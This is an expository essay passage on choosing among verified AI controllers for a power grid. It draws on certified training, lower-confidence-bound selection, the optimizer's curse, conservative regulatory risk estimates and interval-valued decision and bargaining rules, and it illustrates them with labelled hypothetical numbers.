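*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes certified training of this kind as sacrificing standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly, for robustness. This resembles the choice of the easily analysed controller C over two better ones. However, robustness itself may require some of the loss in accuracy, which a designer might gladly accept, so we can't attribute all of it to slack.

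Jovanović and colleagues tested the expectation that tighter bounds would reduce the problem. They used several verifiers based on convex relaxations, which replace the exact set of values each layer can output with a simpler set that contains it. The loosest, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range for each number through the network and ignores how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer computes their difference. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1. Tighter relaxations keep track of such dependencies.

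Jovanović and colleagues compared the tightness of the relaxations by applying each one to the same ordinarily trained network, which classifies handwritten digits, and measuring the area under the curve of certified robustness against ε. They then trained the same kind of network with each relaxation and measured each trained network's certified robustness at ε = 0.3.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness on a fixed network | Certified robustness after training |
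|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation produced the network with the highest certified robustness, which is the paradox in the paper's title. The paradox is most striking for hBox, which provably gives strictly tighter bounds than IBP on any fixed network.

The fault lies in how training searches for a network, since Jovanović and colleagues prove that a strictly tighter relaxation could never lead to lower certified robustness if training always found the best one. In practice, training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights improves the score fastest. With some tighter relaxations, the score jumps at certain weights, and the gradient on one side of a jump gives no information about the other side. With others, small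 changes in the weights alter the shape of the score so much that the search misses better networks. The 2024 paper's remedy is to smooth the score before following its gradient, which makes tight relaxations usable in training.

This difficulty could arise in a search along the Pareto frontier like the one ARIA's call for proposals suggested. A verifier that is tighter on every policy could lead such a search to a worse compromise. Parties who compare three finished controllers don't have this difficulty, because they can look at every score.

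Even with a perfect search, the theorem guarantees only a higher certified score. Suppose a stakeholder chooses between two policies with true satisfaction probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. One verifier certifies 0.85 and 0.80, so the stakeholder picks the better policy. A verifier that is tighter for both certifies 0.86 and 0.89, so the stakeholder picks the worse one. The certified score of the chosen policy rises from 0.85 to 0.89, but the true probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

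Two further findings suggest that choosing by bounds need not worsen the chosen policy so much. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks IBP can certify can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. So there may be policies that are both excellent and easy to verify, although current training falls far short of finding them. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* reports that the leading methods deliberately train with bounds tighter than a valid proof would allow, because this improves performance. A guarantee for the finished network still needs a valid bound. Bargaining parties could likewise choose a policy with one set of numbers and then check it with another.

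### Picking the highest lower bound

Researchers who choose policies from a fixed set of records have compared lower bounds with the alternatives directly. This problem arises when a designer has logs of past decisions but cannot run new trials. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a simple version with k options. The records contain nᵢ results for option i, and the designer must pick one option. The rules they compare all choose the option with the highest value of

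average result of option i + α/√nᵢ.

If α is 0, this is the plain average. If α is negative, the rule subtracts more from options with fewer results, and with α = −√(2 log(k/δ)) it picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With the corresponding positive α, it picks the option with the highest upper bound. Xiao and colleagues judge a rule by its regret, the value of the best option minus the expected value of the one the rule picks.

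Their first findings don't show that caution is best. In the worst case over all problems with the given numbers of results, no rule can have a regret much below 1/√n, where n is the number of results for the least-tested option. Every rule with an α between the two extremes achieves this rate, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, even if α differs between options.

For three options with 1,000 results each, the theorem guarantees only that regret is at most about 0.59. The household probabilities of the three grid controllers differ by at most 0.07, so a rule could always pick the worst controller and still satisfy the guarantee.

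Choosing by the lower bound works well when at least one good option has many results, since its bound will then be high. Choosing by the upper bound works well when all the options worse than some good one have many results, because they can then be ruled out. Choosing by plain averages needs both conditions to hold for the same good option. In simulations with 100 options, the lower bound did best when the records came mostly from the best or tenth-best option, and the upper bound did best when the records had very few results for the good options and many for the rest.

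Xiao and colleagues use this to argue for lower bounds in typical cases. Suppose we choose m of the k options at random and give them unlimited results, while the others get one result each. The researchers derived a limit on each rule's regret, and the limit is smaller for the lower-bound rule than for the upper-bound rule with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This minimum is 1/2 for two options, 2/3 for three, and over 0.99 for ten options of which five are well tested. The upper-bound rule has the smaller limit only if the well-tested options are exactly the worst ones. Simulations that measured the regret itself showed the same pattern, and the lower-bound rule did better in a larger share of cases as k grew.

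The assumption that well-tested options are a random selection matters a lot here. In many real records, the well-tested options are better than random because competent people tended to choose them. With formal verification, they could be worse than random if better policies are harder to certify, as the pendulum experiments suggested they might be. That would be close to the one case where choosing the highest lower bound is the wrong rule.

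Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do well in every case. For any rule, there are problems where its regret is arbitrarily many times larger than that of some other rule with an equally good worst case. However, the theorem concerns the ratio between the two regrets, and both can be very small. Its proof uses two options whose values differ by at least 0.5, so with plenty of results both rules almost always choose correctly.

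A more useful result for certified intervals needs no statistics. If every true value lies in its interval, picking the option with the highest lower bound loses at most the width of the best option's interval. Xiao and colleagues credit this result to Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, though they suspect it was already folklore. It holds because the chosen policy's p is at least its own L, which is at least the best policy's L, so the loss can't exceed the best policy's slack. If the households alone chose among the three controllers by their lower bounds, they would pick C, with p = 0.88 and L = 0.87, and lose 0.07 compared with B, whose slack is 0.14.

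The argument extends to some of the bargaining rules. If both certified gains are positive and d is known, replacing p by L cannot increase the product of gains. By the same chain of inequalities, the loss in the true Nash product is then at most the difference between the best policy's true and certified products. On the grid this limit is 0.0180 − 0.0011 = 0.0169, and the actual loss from choosing C is 0.0100. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules have similar limits, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not, because it divides by the largest certified gains, which are also too small. For instance, C gives each party at least 60% of its largest certified gain, but the true shares are 63% for the operator and 53% for the households.

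A limit on the product barely constrains any one party's result, since one side can gain and another lose while the product stays almost the same. The limit is also weakest when the best policy has the loosest bound. Xiao and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they look for a criterion that favors choosing by the lower bound over the other two rules. The criterion they find divides the regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. Under it, the lower bound has a nearly optimal worst case, and the other two rules can do arbitrarily badly. But this criterion penalizes mistakes less when the best option is hard to evaluate, which is the case the stakeholders worry about.

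### Why plain estimates disappoint

If lower bounds can favour the wrong policy, the parties might prefer unbiased estimates, such as the share of successful trials. But *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that someone who compares several options using imperfect estimates and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate tends to be one that happened to be too high.

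When three options are all worth 0 and their independent estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the true values are 1 apart, the chance of picking the best option rises from 0.33 to 0.73 and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are 2 apart, the chance is 0.92 and the expected disappointment is 0.21. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper. The original had given the disappointment as only 0.22 and 0.05 in the last two cases because of an error in the simulation.

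The effect is large enough to matter on the grid. Suppose three controllers each protect vulnerable households with probability 0.90, and each goes through 100 trials. The highest observed success rate among them will average about 92.5%. With ten such controllers, it will average about 94.4%. If the households would be protected with probability 0.80 without an agreement, a true gain of 0.10 appears as 0.144 with ten controllers. The households could even accept a policy that leaves them worse off than no agreement. Requiring a valid lower bound above 0.80 would prevent this.

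A proven lower bound avoids this kind of disappointment, since the true value can't be lower, but it doesn't necessarily affect which policy the parties pick. When every option has the same number of results, each of Xiao and colleagues' rules adds or subtracts the same amount for every option, so they all pick the same one. In bargaining, even an equal subtraction can change the choice, as the constant slack on the dial did. Results about a single score can therefore understate the effect of conservatism when a choice has to balance several scores.

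As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods, which combine it with prior beliefs. Suppose engineers expect controllers of this type to have household probabilities centred on 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03. One controller succeeds in 96 of 100 trials and another in 960 of 1,000. The adjusted estimates are roughly 0.93 and 0.955, because the longer test gets more weight relative to the prior. The exact 95% lower bounds are 0.911 and 0.948. Both methods lower the less-tested controller's score more, but the Bayesian adjustment moves it towards a typical value rather than the pessimistic one given by the lower bound.

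This is harder to apply to certified bounds, because the parties would first have to agree on where each true value is likely to lie within its interval, and each party would gain from a belief that favours its preferred policy.

### Reducing a risk and accepting a policy

Safety regulators have worked with uneven conservatism for much longer than the designers of AI verifiers have. In the nuclear industry, a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often various chains of events would damage a reactor's core. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how to handle parts of the assessment that lack a detailed model. It describes three types of analysis that can show such a part to be unimportant.

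A bounding analysis, the most conservative type, must assume the worst credible outcome and an upper limit on its likelihood. For example, an analyst might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that no fire suppression works. An analysis that uses an upper limit for only the outcome or only the likelihood is conservative but not bounding. The least conservative type is realistic but limited. Analysts can start with a bounding analysis and move to a more realistic one if the first is inconclusive.

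This saves effort when the question is whether a risk is small enough to leave out. It also leaves the final numbers with different amounts of slack, because an analyst has no reason to refine an estimate that has already passed. Drouin and colleagues recommend showing the decision maker the results for each contributor to the risk as well as the total, so that at least the main conservatisms are visible.

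An example shows why the total isn't enough. Suppose a bounding analysis estimates that fires cause core damage 4 times per million years, when the true figure is 1, and a realistic analysis puts the figure for pipe breaks at 2. If the limit for the total is 10, the plant passes with either the conservative total of 6 or the true total of 3. But if the owner can afford to reduce only one risk and relies on these estimates, it will work on fires, although pipe breaks cause core damage twice as often. Drouin and colleagues mainly address comparisons with acceptance limits, whereas bargaining is more like the owner's decision.

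Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, argue against using conservative estimates in this kind of decision. They examine how US agencies estimated cancer risks, particularly the Environmental Protection Agency, which aimed for a "plausible upper bound". In one example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but the agency overestimates the risk from A by a factor of two and the risk from B by a factor of ten. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A, so the agency controls the less dangerous substance more strictly. If the two are substitutes, banning B also increases the use of A.

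Such differences arise easily because cautious assumptions multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst doubles the expected value of each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, choosing between two plausible values for each of three factors changed the risk estimate by a factor of 35,000.

More testing can make the bias worse. The EPA used results from the most sensitive animal it had data on, so, as Nichols and Zeckhauser point out, the overestimate tends to grow with the number of species tested. The same is true of a worst case over world models, because each model the household body's engineers add can lower the body's bound but never raise it.

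Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that regulators are likely to overcontrol the most uncertain risks. Their main real example is a 1985 decision to cut the amount of lead in petrol. Critics objected that the change could increase exposure to benzene, a carcinogen. The benzene estimate extrapolated from workers' exposures down to levels more than 1,000 times lower, while the lead estimate counted only effects that studies had documented near current levels. This comparison could have blocked a rule whose benefits were at least three times its costs. The rule went ahead because even the inflated estimate of the benzene risk was small, at fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations, and further analysis suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene emissions overall. The case illustrates how unequally cautious the estimates were, but it doesn't show a wrong decision. For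 the broader claim, Nichols and Zeckhauser rely on a review by John Morrall, which found that cancer rules tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules. That pattern could have other causes, such as a special dread of cancer.

Uncertainty raises a conservative risk estimate, and the effect depends on what the agency is deciding. An agency choosing which risk to reduce will pick the one with the highest estimate, which is why the most uncertain risks receive the most protection here. If it is instead choosing which product or policy to accept, it will avoid the one with the highest estimated risk, so uncertainty counts against an option. The worry that bargaining over bounds favours whatever is easy to verify is about this second kind of decision, so the evidence here doesn't contradict it.

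Nichols and Zeckhauser also give an example of the second kind. A person must accept exposure to one of two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer with probability 1 in 10,000 per year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer with probability 1 in 1,000 per year. The worst case for B is ten times as bad as A, so a person following a cautious rule picks A. But the overall risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, half the risk from A. Nichols and Zeckhauser call picking A the "chemical A mistake". The grid parties do something similar when they choose controller C because of their bounds.

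Drug approval is also an acceptance decision. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves relative to harm from keeping useful ones off the market, partly to avoid blame. A similar imbalance can enter a bargain through the disagreement point. Nichols and Zeckhauser observe that new products must be proved safe, while existing ones remain "innocent until proved guilty" and their risks often go unassessed.

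Bargaining over policies involves both kinds of decision, so slack on the grid could move the choice in opposite directions. Because the parties accept one policy and reject the others, slack that differs between policies disadvantages those that are hard to verify, as it does an uncertain product. The parties also decide how much of one requirement to trade for the other, and in that decision a constant slack can get a stakeholder more, just as an exaggerated risk gets more protection.

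Nichols and Zeckhauser would replace upper bounds with expected values. If experts give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the conservative estimate but nearly twice the most likely one. They accept that this is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the probabilities objectively for several steps of a cancer assessment, and assessors can only ask a number of experts.

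They argue that risk aversion is no reason to choose chemical A, because the person either gets cancer or doesn't, and only the probability matters. Even a person with maxmin preferences would agree if the probabilities were known to be 95% and 5%. But such a person could reasonably prefer A if nobody knows the 5% figure.

They also reject the idea that an agency should overstate cancer risks because people find cancer an especially bad way to die. If people do feel that way, the agency should give each cancer death more weight and leave the risk estimate unchanged. The same applies to vulnerable households on the grid. Parties who think these households deserve priority can give them a larger exponent in the Nash product, where everyone can see and debate it. A loose bound may also favour the households, but the size of that advantage would be accidental.

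## Choosing between policies by whole intervals

The expected values that Nichols and Zeckhauser favour require probabilities that a verifier does not supply, but many verifiers do supply an upper bound U as well as L. The parties can then compare whole intervals, so that a policy with a loose lower bound gets some credit for how good it might be. Suppose the verifier returns the following intervals for the three grid controllers. (The intervals and the arithmetic on them are hypothetical and do not come from a published source.)

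| Policy | Requirement 1 | Requirement 2 | Range of the Nash product | True Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.95, 0.97] | [0.82, 0.95] | 0.0030 to 0.0255 | 0.0160 |
| B | [0.91, 0.93] | [0.81, 0.99] | 0.0011 to 0.0247 | 0.0180 |
| C | [0.89, 0.91] | [0.87, 0.89] | 0.0063 to 0.0099 | 0.0080 |

As long as both gains are positive, raising either score raises the Nash product, so the product is smallest when both scores are at their lower bounds and largest when both are at their upper bounds. For A, this gives 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.0030 and 0.17 × 0.15 = 0.0255. The calculation would fail if a score could be below d, because two negative gains have a positive product, but every lower bound here is above 0.80.

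### What the intervals rule out

Interval dominance excludes a policy if the upper end of its interval is below the lower end of another policy's interval. If the intervals are valid, an excluded policy is certainly worse than another policy, so the best policy is never excluded. On the grid, the highest lower end is C's 0.0063. All three upper ends are above it, so interval dominance excludes none of the policies.

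The usual objection to such a rule is that it leaves people unable to choose. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, finds that it often leaves too many options, and in his example of four investments it excludes none. If the parties cannot choose, they keep the existing arrangements, which are provably worse than all three controllers on both requirements.

However, a dominance test may leave more than one option. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a consensus that decisions should respect dominance, and calls choice among the undominated actions the "fundamentally hard part". Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, notes that the set of surviving options shrinks as information becomes more precise. The worst-case and best-case rules lack this property and usually select a single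 option even under complete ignorance. When interval dominance leaves all three controllers, the parties at least learn that the intervals alone do not determine which one to choose.

A more decisive comparison treats the lower and upper ends of the intervals separately. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) studies preferences that rank one option above another only if both its best case and its worst case are better. A beats B on both, with a lower end of 0.0030 against 0.0011 and an upper end of 0.0255 against 0.0247. C has the highest lower end and the lowest upper end, so it is unranked against either. Bardier and colleagues describe a trade-off between conviction and decisiveness, and say that their criterion favours decisiveness more than earlier ones do. On the grid, the extra decisiveness leaves A and C but excludes B, which is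 truly the best policy. The ranges for A and B overlap almost entirely, and comparing their ends doesn't show where the true values lie within them.

Incomplete rankings also cause problems when the parties make a series of choices. Since C is unranked against both A and B, the parties could replace A with C one year and C with B the next. Each change is permissible, but they end up with B, which the same comparison ranks below A. They could avoid this particular sequence by remembering that they gave up A. Adam Elga has argued more generally that imprecise probabilities violate a principle of sequential choice that single probabilities satisfy. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga does not establish this.

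Another interval order compares centres and widths. Zhang, Liu and Huang (2025), in *Approximate solutions in multiobjective interval-valued optimization problems*, rank one interval of losses ahead of another if its centre and width are both smaller. For scores, the corresponding order ranks an interval ahead if its centre is higher and its width is smaller. It again puts A ahead of B and leaves C unranked. But because the order rewards precision for its own sake, it can fail to rank a score ahead of one that is certainly lower. For example, a score known to lie between 0.90 and 0.95 is unranked against one known to be exactly 0.85, because the first interval is wider.

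### Rules that name one policy

If the parties want a single answer, they need a rule that goes beyond dominance. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) observes that people often pick such a rule because it is familiar or easy to compute. The table applies the main candidate rules to the ranges of the Nash product.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.0030 | 0.0011 | 0.0063 | C |
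| Best case | 0.0255 | 0.0247 | 0.0099 | A |
| Midpoints of the scores | 0.0136 | 0.0120 | 0.0080 | A |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.1 on the upper end | 0.0053 | 0.0035 | 0.0067 | C |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.3 on the upper end | 0.0098 | 0.0082 | 0.0074 | A |
| Minimax regret (smallest is best) | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0192 | C |

None of them picks B, and nothing in the intervals identifies it as the best policy. The intervals also allow true household probabilities of 0.93 for A and 0.88 for B. With the frequency scores unchanged, the products would then be 0.0208 and 0.0096, and A would be the best policy. A rule that uses only the intervals must choose the same policy in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. At the true scores, choosing A instead of B lowers the product by 0.0020, whereas choosing C lowers it by 0.0100.

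The worst-case rule guarantees a product of at least 0.0063, which a party with maxmin preferences may want. The best-case rule is hard to defend for safety requirements because it favors policies about which little is known. An unexamined policy has an interval of [0, 1] for each requirement, so its best case is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, and the rule would choose it over all three controllers.

Taking midpoints is reasonable if every value in an interval is equally likely. It resembles the Laplace criterion, which averages a policy's results over all possible states. But such averages depend on how one describes the possibilities. Denœux gives an example with three economic scenarios, in which the criterion selects one investment. He then splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars. That scenario now counts twice in the average, and the criterion selects a different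 investment.

The choice of scale has a similar effect with intervals. Engineers often put rare failures on a logarithmic scale. B's household failure probability lies between 0.01 and 0.19, and the midpoint is about 0.044 on that scale, compared with 0.10 on a linear scale. If the parties use logarithmic midpoints throughout, the products are 0.0170 for A, 0.0189 for B and 0.0081 for C, so they choose B. B is the correct choice, but the parties had no reason to prefer that scale based on the intervals alone.

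### How much weight the upper bound should get

The Hurwicz criterion scores a policy by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, the same form as the rule Danan and colleagues used to complete a group's ranking. If w is the weight on the upper end, A scores 0.0030 + 0.0225w and C scores 0.0063 + 0.0036w. These are equal at w ≈ 0.175, so the criterion picks C below that weight and A above it. It never picks B, because A's interval is higher than B's at both ends.

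Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz argued for looking only at the two ends of an interval. Denœux lists their four axioms for choice under complete ignorance.

- If some options drop out and at least one of the chosen options remains, the choice from the smaller set consists of the chosen options that remain.
- Relabelling the options and the states makes no difference.
- Deleting a state that duplicates another makes no difference.
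- An option that dominates a chosen option is also chosen, and an option dominated by a rejected one is also rejected.

With some regularity assumptions, these axioms imply that the choice can depend only on the best and worst consequences of each option. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) reports that the conclusion also holds under weaker conditions. The Laplace criterion violates the third axiom, as the Mars example shows.

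But the axioms do not determine the weight, and critics call any particular value arbitrary. One reply is that the weight is a preference, so someone has to state it. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021), which applies the criterion to choosing treatments, leaves the weights to the user and allows different ones for outcomes with and without treatment. Bardier and colleagues show that one way of completing their incomplete ranking produces a rule of this type with a unique weight. This fixes the weight for someone whose complete preferences are already known, but does not help parties still deciding how cautious to be.

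Another reply is that the exact weight often doesn't matter. In an example in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), the same action is best whenever the weight on the worst case is below about 0.9999. On the grid, parties can choose A if they agree only that the upper end should get a weight of at least 0.2.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the threshold depends on the scale of the score. The Nash solution maximises both the product and its logarithm, so parties who know the true scores can use either. But if parties who have only intervals apply the Hurwicz criterion to the logarithms, the threshold rises from 0.175 to about 0.44. A weight of 0.3 then selects C instead of A, although the parties are no more cautious.

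It makes more sense to apply the weight to each satisfaction probability before multiplying the gains, since a probability has a fixed scale. If both parties give the upper end the same weight, they choose C when that weight is below about 0.193. The rule from Gajdos and colleagues mixes the worst case with the centre of the set. If the centre is the midpoint of the interval, a party whose dislike of imprecision is ε gives the upper end a weight of (1 − ε)/2. Two parties with the same ε would then choose C only if ε exceeded about 0.61.

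The operator and the household body can also use different weights, so that each decides how cautious to be. But no pair of weights makes them choose B. The household body's gain from B is at most 0.19/0.15, or 1.27, times its gain from A, when it gives the upper end full weight. The operator's gain from B is at most 0.13/0.17, or 0.76, times its gain from A. The product of the two gains is therefore at most 97% as large for B as for A.

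### Regret and the policies left on the table

Under minimax regret, the parties choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. For given true scores, a policy's regret is the best available product minus that policy's product, which is how much the parties lose by not choosing the best policy. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes the result as "uniformly nearest to optimal" among the available actions.

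If the intervals vary independently, A's regret is largest when A is at the bottom of its range and B is at the top of its own, which gives 0.0247 − 0.0030 = 0.0217. B's largest regret is 0.0255 − 0.0011 = 0.0244. C's is 0.0255 − 0.0063 = 0.0192, the smallest of the three, so the rule picks C.

Minimax regret and the worst-case rule can disagree sharply. In an example from Manski, judges had given sentence *a* to 11% of offenders in Utah, of whom 23% had a good outcome, and sentence *b* to the other 89%, of whom 41% did. If we assume nothing about how offenders would have fared under the sentence they didn't get, the success rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.92 if all offenders got sentence *a*, and from 0.36 to 0.47 if all got *b*. The worst-case rule picks *b*. Minimax regret picks *a*, despite its much wider interval, because its largest regret is 0.45, against 0.55 for *b*.

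With only two options and independent intervals, minimax regret always picks the one with the higher midpoint. The regret of A against C is at most the upper end of C minus the lower end of A, and the regret of C against A is at most the upper end of A minus the lower end of C. The first is smaller exactly when the two ends of A have the larger sum. C has a lower midpoint than either A or B, so minimax regret would reject it in a direct comparison with either. The largest possible regret is 0.0192 for C and 0.0069 for A when only those two are available, and 0.0184 for C and 0.0088 for B when A is missing. Minimax regret picks C from all three because A and B could each have a large regret relative to the other.

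Withdrawing B therefore moves the choice from C to A, even though the rule would not have chosen B. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of Nash's four axioms. In Denœux's investment example, adding an option that the rule rejects likewise changes which of the other options it chooses. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which is mainly about infrastructure investment, finds the failure very widespread. The worst-case rule avoids it because it scores each option by itself. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that a regret minimiser's choices, by contrast, may not fit any single ranking.

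Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, but Manski does not consider it a sound reason to dismiss the rule. The best reply is that only some rejected options can change the choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker axiom that minimax regret does satisfy. Under this axiom, if the added options are never strictly the best in any state, the rule either keeps its original choice or picks one of the new options. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that dominated options therefore cannot act as decoys.

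The policy with scores (0.99, 0.81), which changed the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice in the first section, cannot affect minimax regret if the parties know its scores, because its product is 0.0019, which is always below C's. B can affect minimax regret because it might be the best policy, as it in fact is. A careful planner could reasonably take that into account. In bargaining, however, the parties may also propose the options, and someone who wanted C would have a reason to keep B on the list.

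### When policies face the same unknowns

Those regrets and interval dominance are both based on the assumption that B could be at its best while A is at its worst. But the controllers face the same storms and demand, so conditions that are bad for one may be bad for all. Comparing policies under the same conditions can therefore show which is better even when their separate intervals don't.

Maximality, proposed by Peter Walley, is a test of this kind. It excludes a policy d if some other policy e does better in every possible case, meaning that the lowest possible value of e's expected gain minus d's is above zero. Troffaes shows that this lowest difference is at least the lower bound for e minus the upper bound for d. Maximality therefore excludes every policy that interval dominance excludes, and sometimes more. The two tests agree when e's expected gain can be at its lowest while d's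 is at its highest.

Troffaes illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%, and six bets.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Range of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Interval dominance excludes only bet 4, which can never match the 2.35 from bet 5. The ranges for bets 1 and 6 overlap heavily, but both bets depend on the same coin. If h is the chance of heads, bet 1 is better than bet 6 by 0.3 − 0.4h, which is at least 0.02, so maximality excludes bet 6 as well.

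E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi advocated, is stricter still. It keeps an option only if some single probability in the allowed range makes it at least as good as all the others. Bet 5 fails this test because bet 2 is worth at least 2.40 if the chance of heads is 40% or less, and bet 3 is worth more than 2.40 otherwise. Maximality keeps bet 5 because neither of those bets beats it throughout the range. However, a lottery that selects bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5 does beat it throughout, since its expected gain is 2.40 whichever way the coin lands.

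If only the six bets are available, the worst-case rule picks bet 5, the only bet that maximality keeps even though it is not the best under any probability in the set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. The three rules can disagree about any option not rejected this way.

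We can apply these tests to the Nash product on the grid. If all the scores vary independently, each of the three policies is best in some possible case, so maximality and E-admissibility exclude none of them. The result changes if the scores are linked. The table compares independence with two kinds of link.

| How the scores vary | Largest regret of A, B and C | Minimax regret picks | Maximality leaves |
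|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0217, 0.0244, 0.0192 | C | A, B, C |
| All at the same relative position in their intervals | 0.0033, 0.0052, 0.0156 | A | A, C |
| B's scores always 0.04 below A's for requirement 1 and 0.05 above for requirement 2 | 0.0069, 0.0022, 0.0184 | B | A, B, C |

In the second row, a single unknown, such as the severity of the weather, moves every score from its lower bound towards its upper bound at the same rate. A then has a higher product than B at every point, by 0.0008 to 0.0019, so maximality excludes B. C is best if the scores are in roughly the lowest fifth of their intervals, and A is best otherwise, so both are E-admissible.

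In the third row, the engineers have found that A and B differ only in one component, whose effect they can calculate exactly. They still don't know how well either policy protects the households, but they know the difference between the two household scores. Because A's score is at least 0.82, B's must be at least 0.87, which raises B's lowest possible product from 0.0011 to 0.0077. Minimax regret and the worst-case rule both pick B. A could still be better than B, but by no more than 0.0001.

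The true scores fit the third row and not the second. Parties who assumed that one unknown moves all the scores together would have excluded the best policy, so parties need evidence that the scores are linked in this way before they assume it.

Such evidence takes more work to obtain. Troffaes counts 2n bounds for interval dominance among n options and n² − n for maximality. With three controllers both numbers are six, but with 100 they are 200 and 9,900. Each bound for maximality also concerns the difference between two policies, so the verifier has to analyse both together in the same world model. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first, since anything it excludes would also fail the stricter tests, but this would save no work on the grid.

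## Bargaining and games with interval or uncertain payoffs

The rules in the previous section give each policy one score for the whole group. Several branches of game theory instead let each party evaluate its own uncertain payoff, and prove which agreements are then efficient or stable. Many of these results need something that a grid with three finished controllers lacks, such as an agreement that the parties can adjust in small steps, revise when they learn more, or turn into money. (The dial, payments and games below are hypothetical, and their arithmetic does not come from a published source.)

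### Choosing a rule before the model is known

Suppose a controller has a dial with a setting x from 0 to 1, and engineers cannot tell which of two world models is correct. Under model 1, the operator gains 0.2(1 − x) over its fallback and the households gain 0.1x. Under model 2, the operator gains 0.1(1 − x) and the households gain 0.2x. The parties must agree on a bargaining rule now, but they will learn which model is correct before anyone sets the dial.

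*Bargaining under Uncertainty and the Monotone Path Solutions* (Bossert, Nosal and Sadanand, 1996) studies bargaining in which the set of feasible payoffs is uncertain. A party with maxmin preferences judges a rule by the lowest gain it might get under that rule. The rule is efficient for such parties if no other plan that sets one outcome for each model would raise everyone's lowest gain.

The table shows how several rules would set the dial. The last three columns are the same for both parties. A party's regret is the most it could have gained under the correct model minus what it does gain, and the average weights the two models equally.

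| Rule | Setting under models 1 and 2 | Gains under model 1 | Gains under model 2 | Worst-case gain | Largest regret | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2, 1/2 | (0.100, 0.050) | (0.050, 0.100) | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Egalitarian | 2/3, 1/3 | (0.067, 0.067) | (0.067, 0.067) | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Equal loss | 1/3, 2/3 | (0.133, 0.033) | (0.033, 0.133) | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
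| Utilitarian | 0, 1 | (0.200, 0) | (0, 0.200) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The Nash rule is not efficient for maxmin parties, because the egalitarian rule raises both parties' worst cases from 0.050 to 0.067. Under the Nash rule, the operator does worse under model 2 and the households do worse under model 1. Both worst cases therefore rise if the parties turn the dial slightly towards the households under model 1 and slightly towards the operator under model 2. Such improvements are impossible only if one model's outcome is at least as good for both parties as the other's.

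On a graph with the operator's gain on the horizontal axis and the households' gain on the vertical axis, the frontier is a line from (0.20, 0) to (0, 0.10) under model 1 and from (0.10, 0) to (0, 0.20) under model 2. Suppose the rule follows a path from the origin that always moves up and to the right, and chooses the point where the path crosses the correct model's frontier. Any two points on the path are ordered in the required way. The diagonal path gives the egalitarian rule. A path along which the operator gains twice as much as the households leads to (0.10, 0.05) under model 1 and (0.08, 0.04) under model 2, and these outcomes are also efficient.

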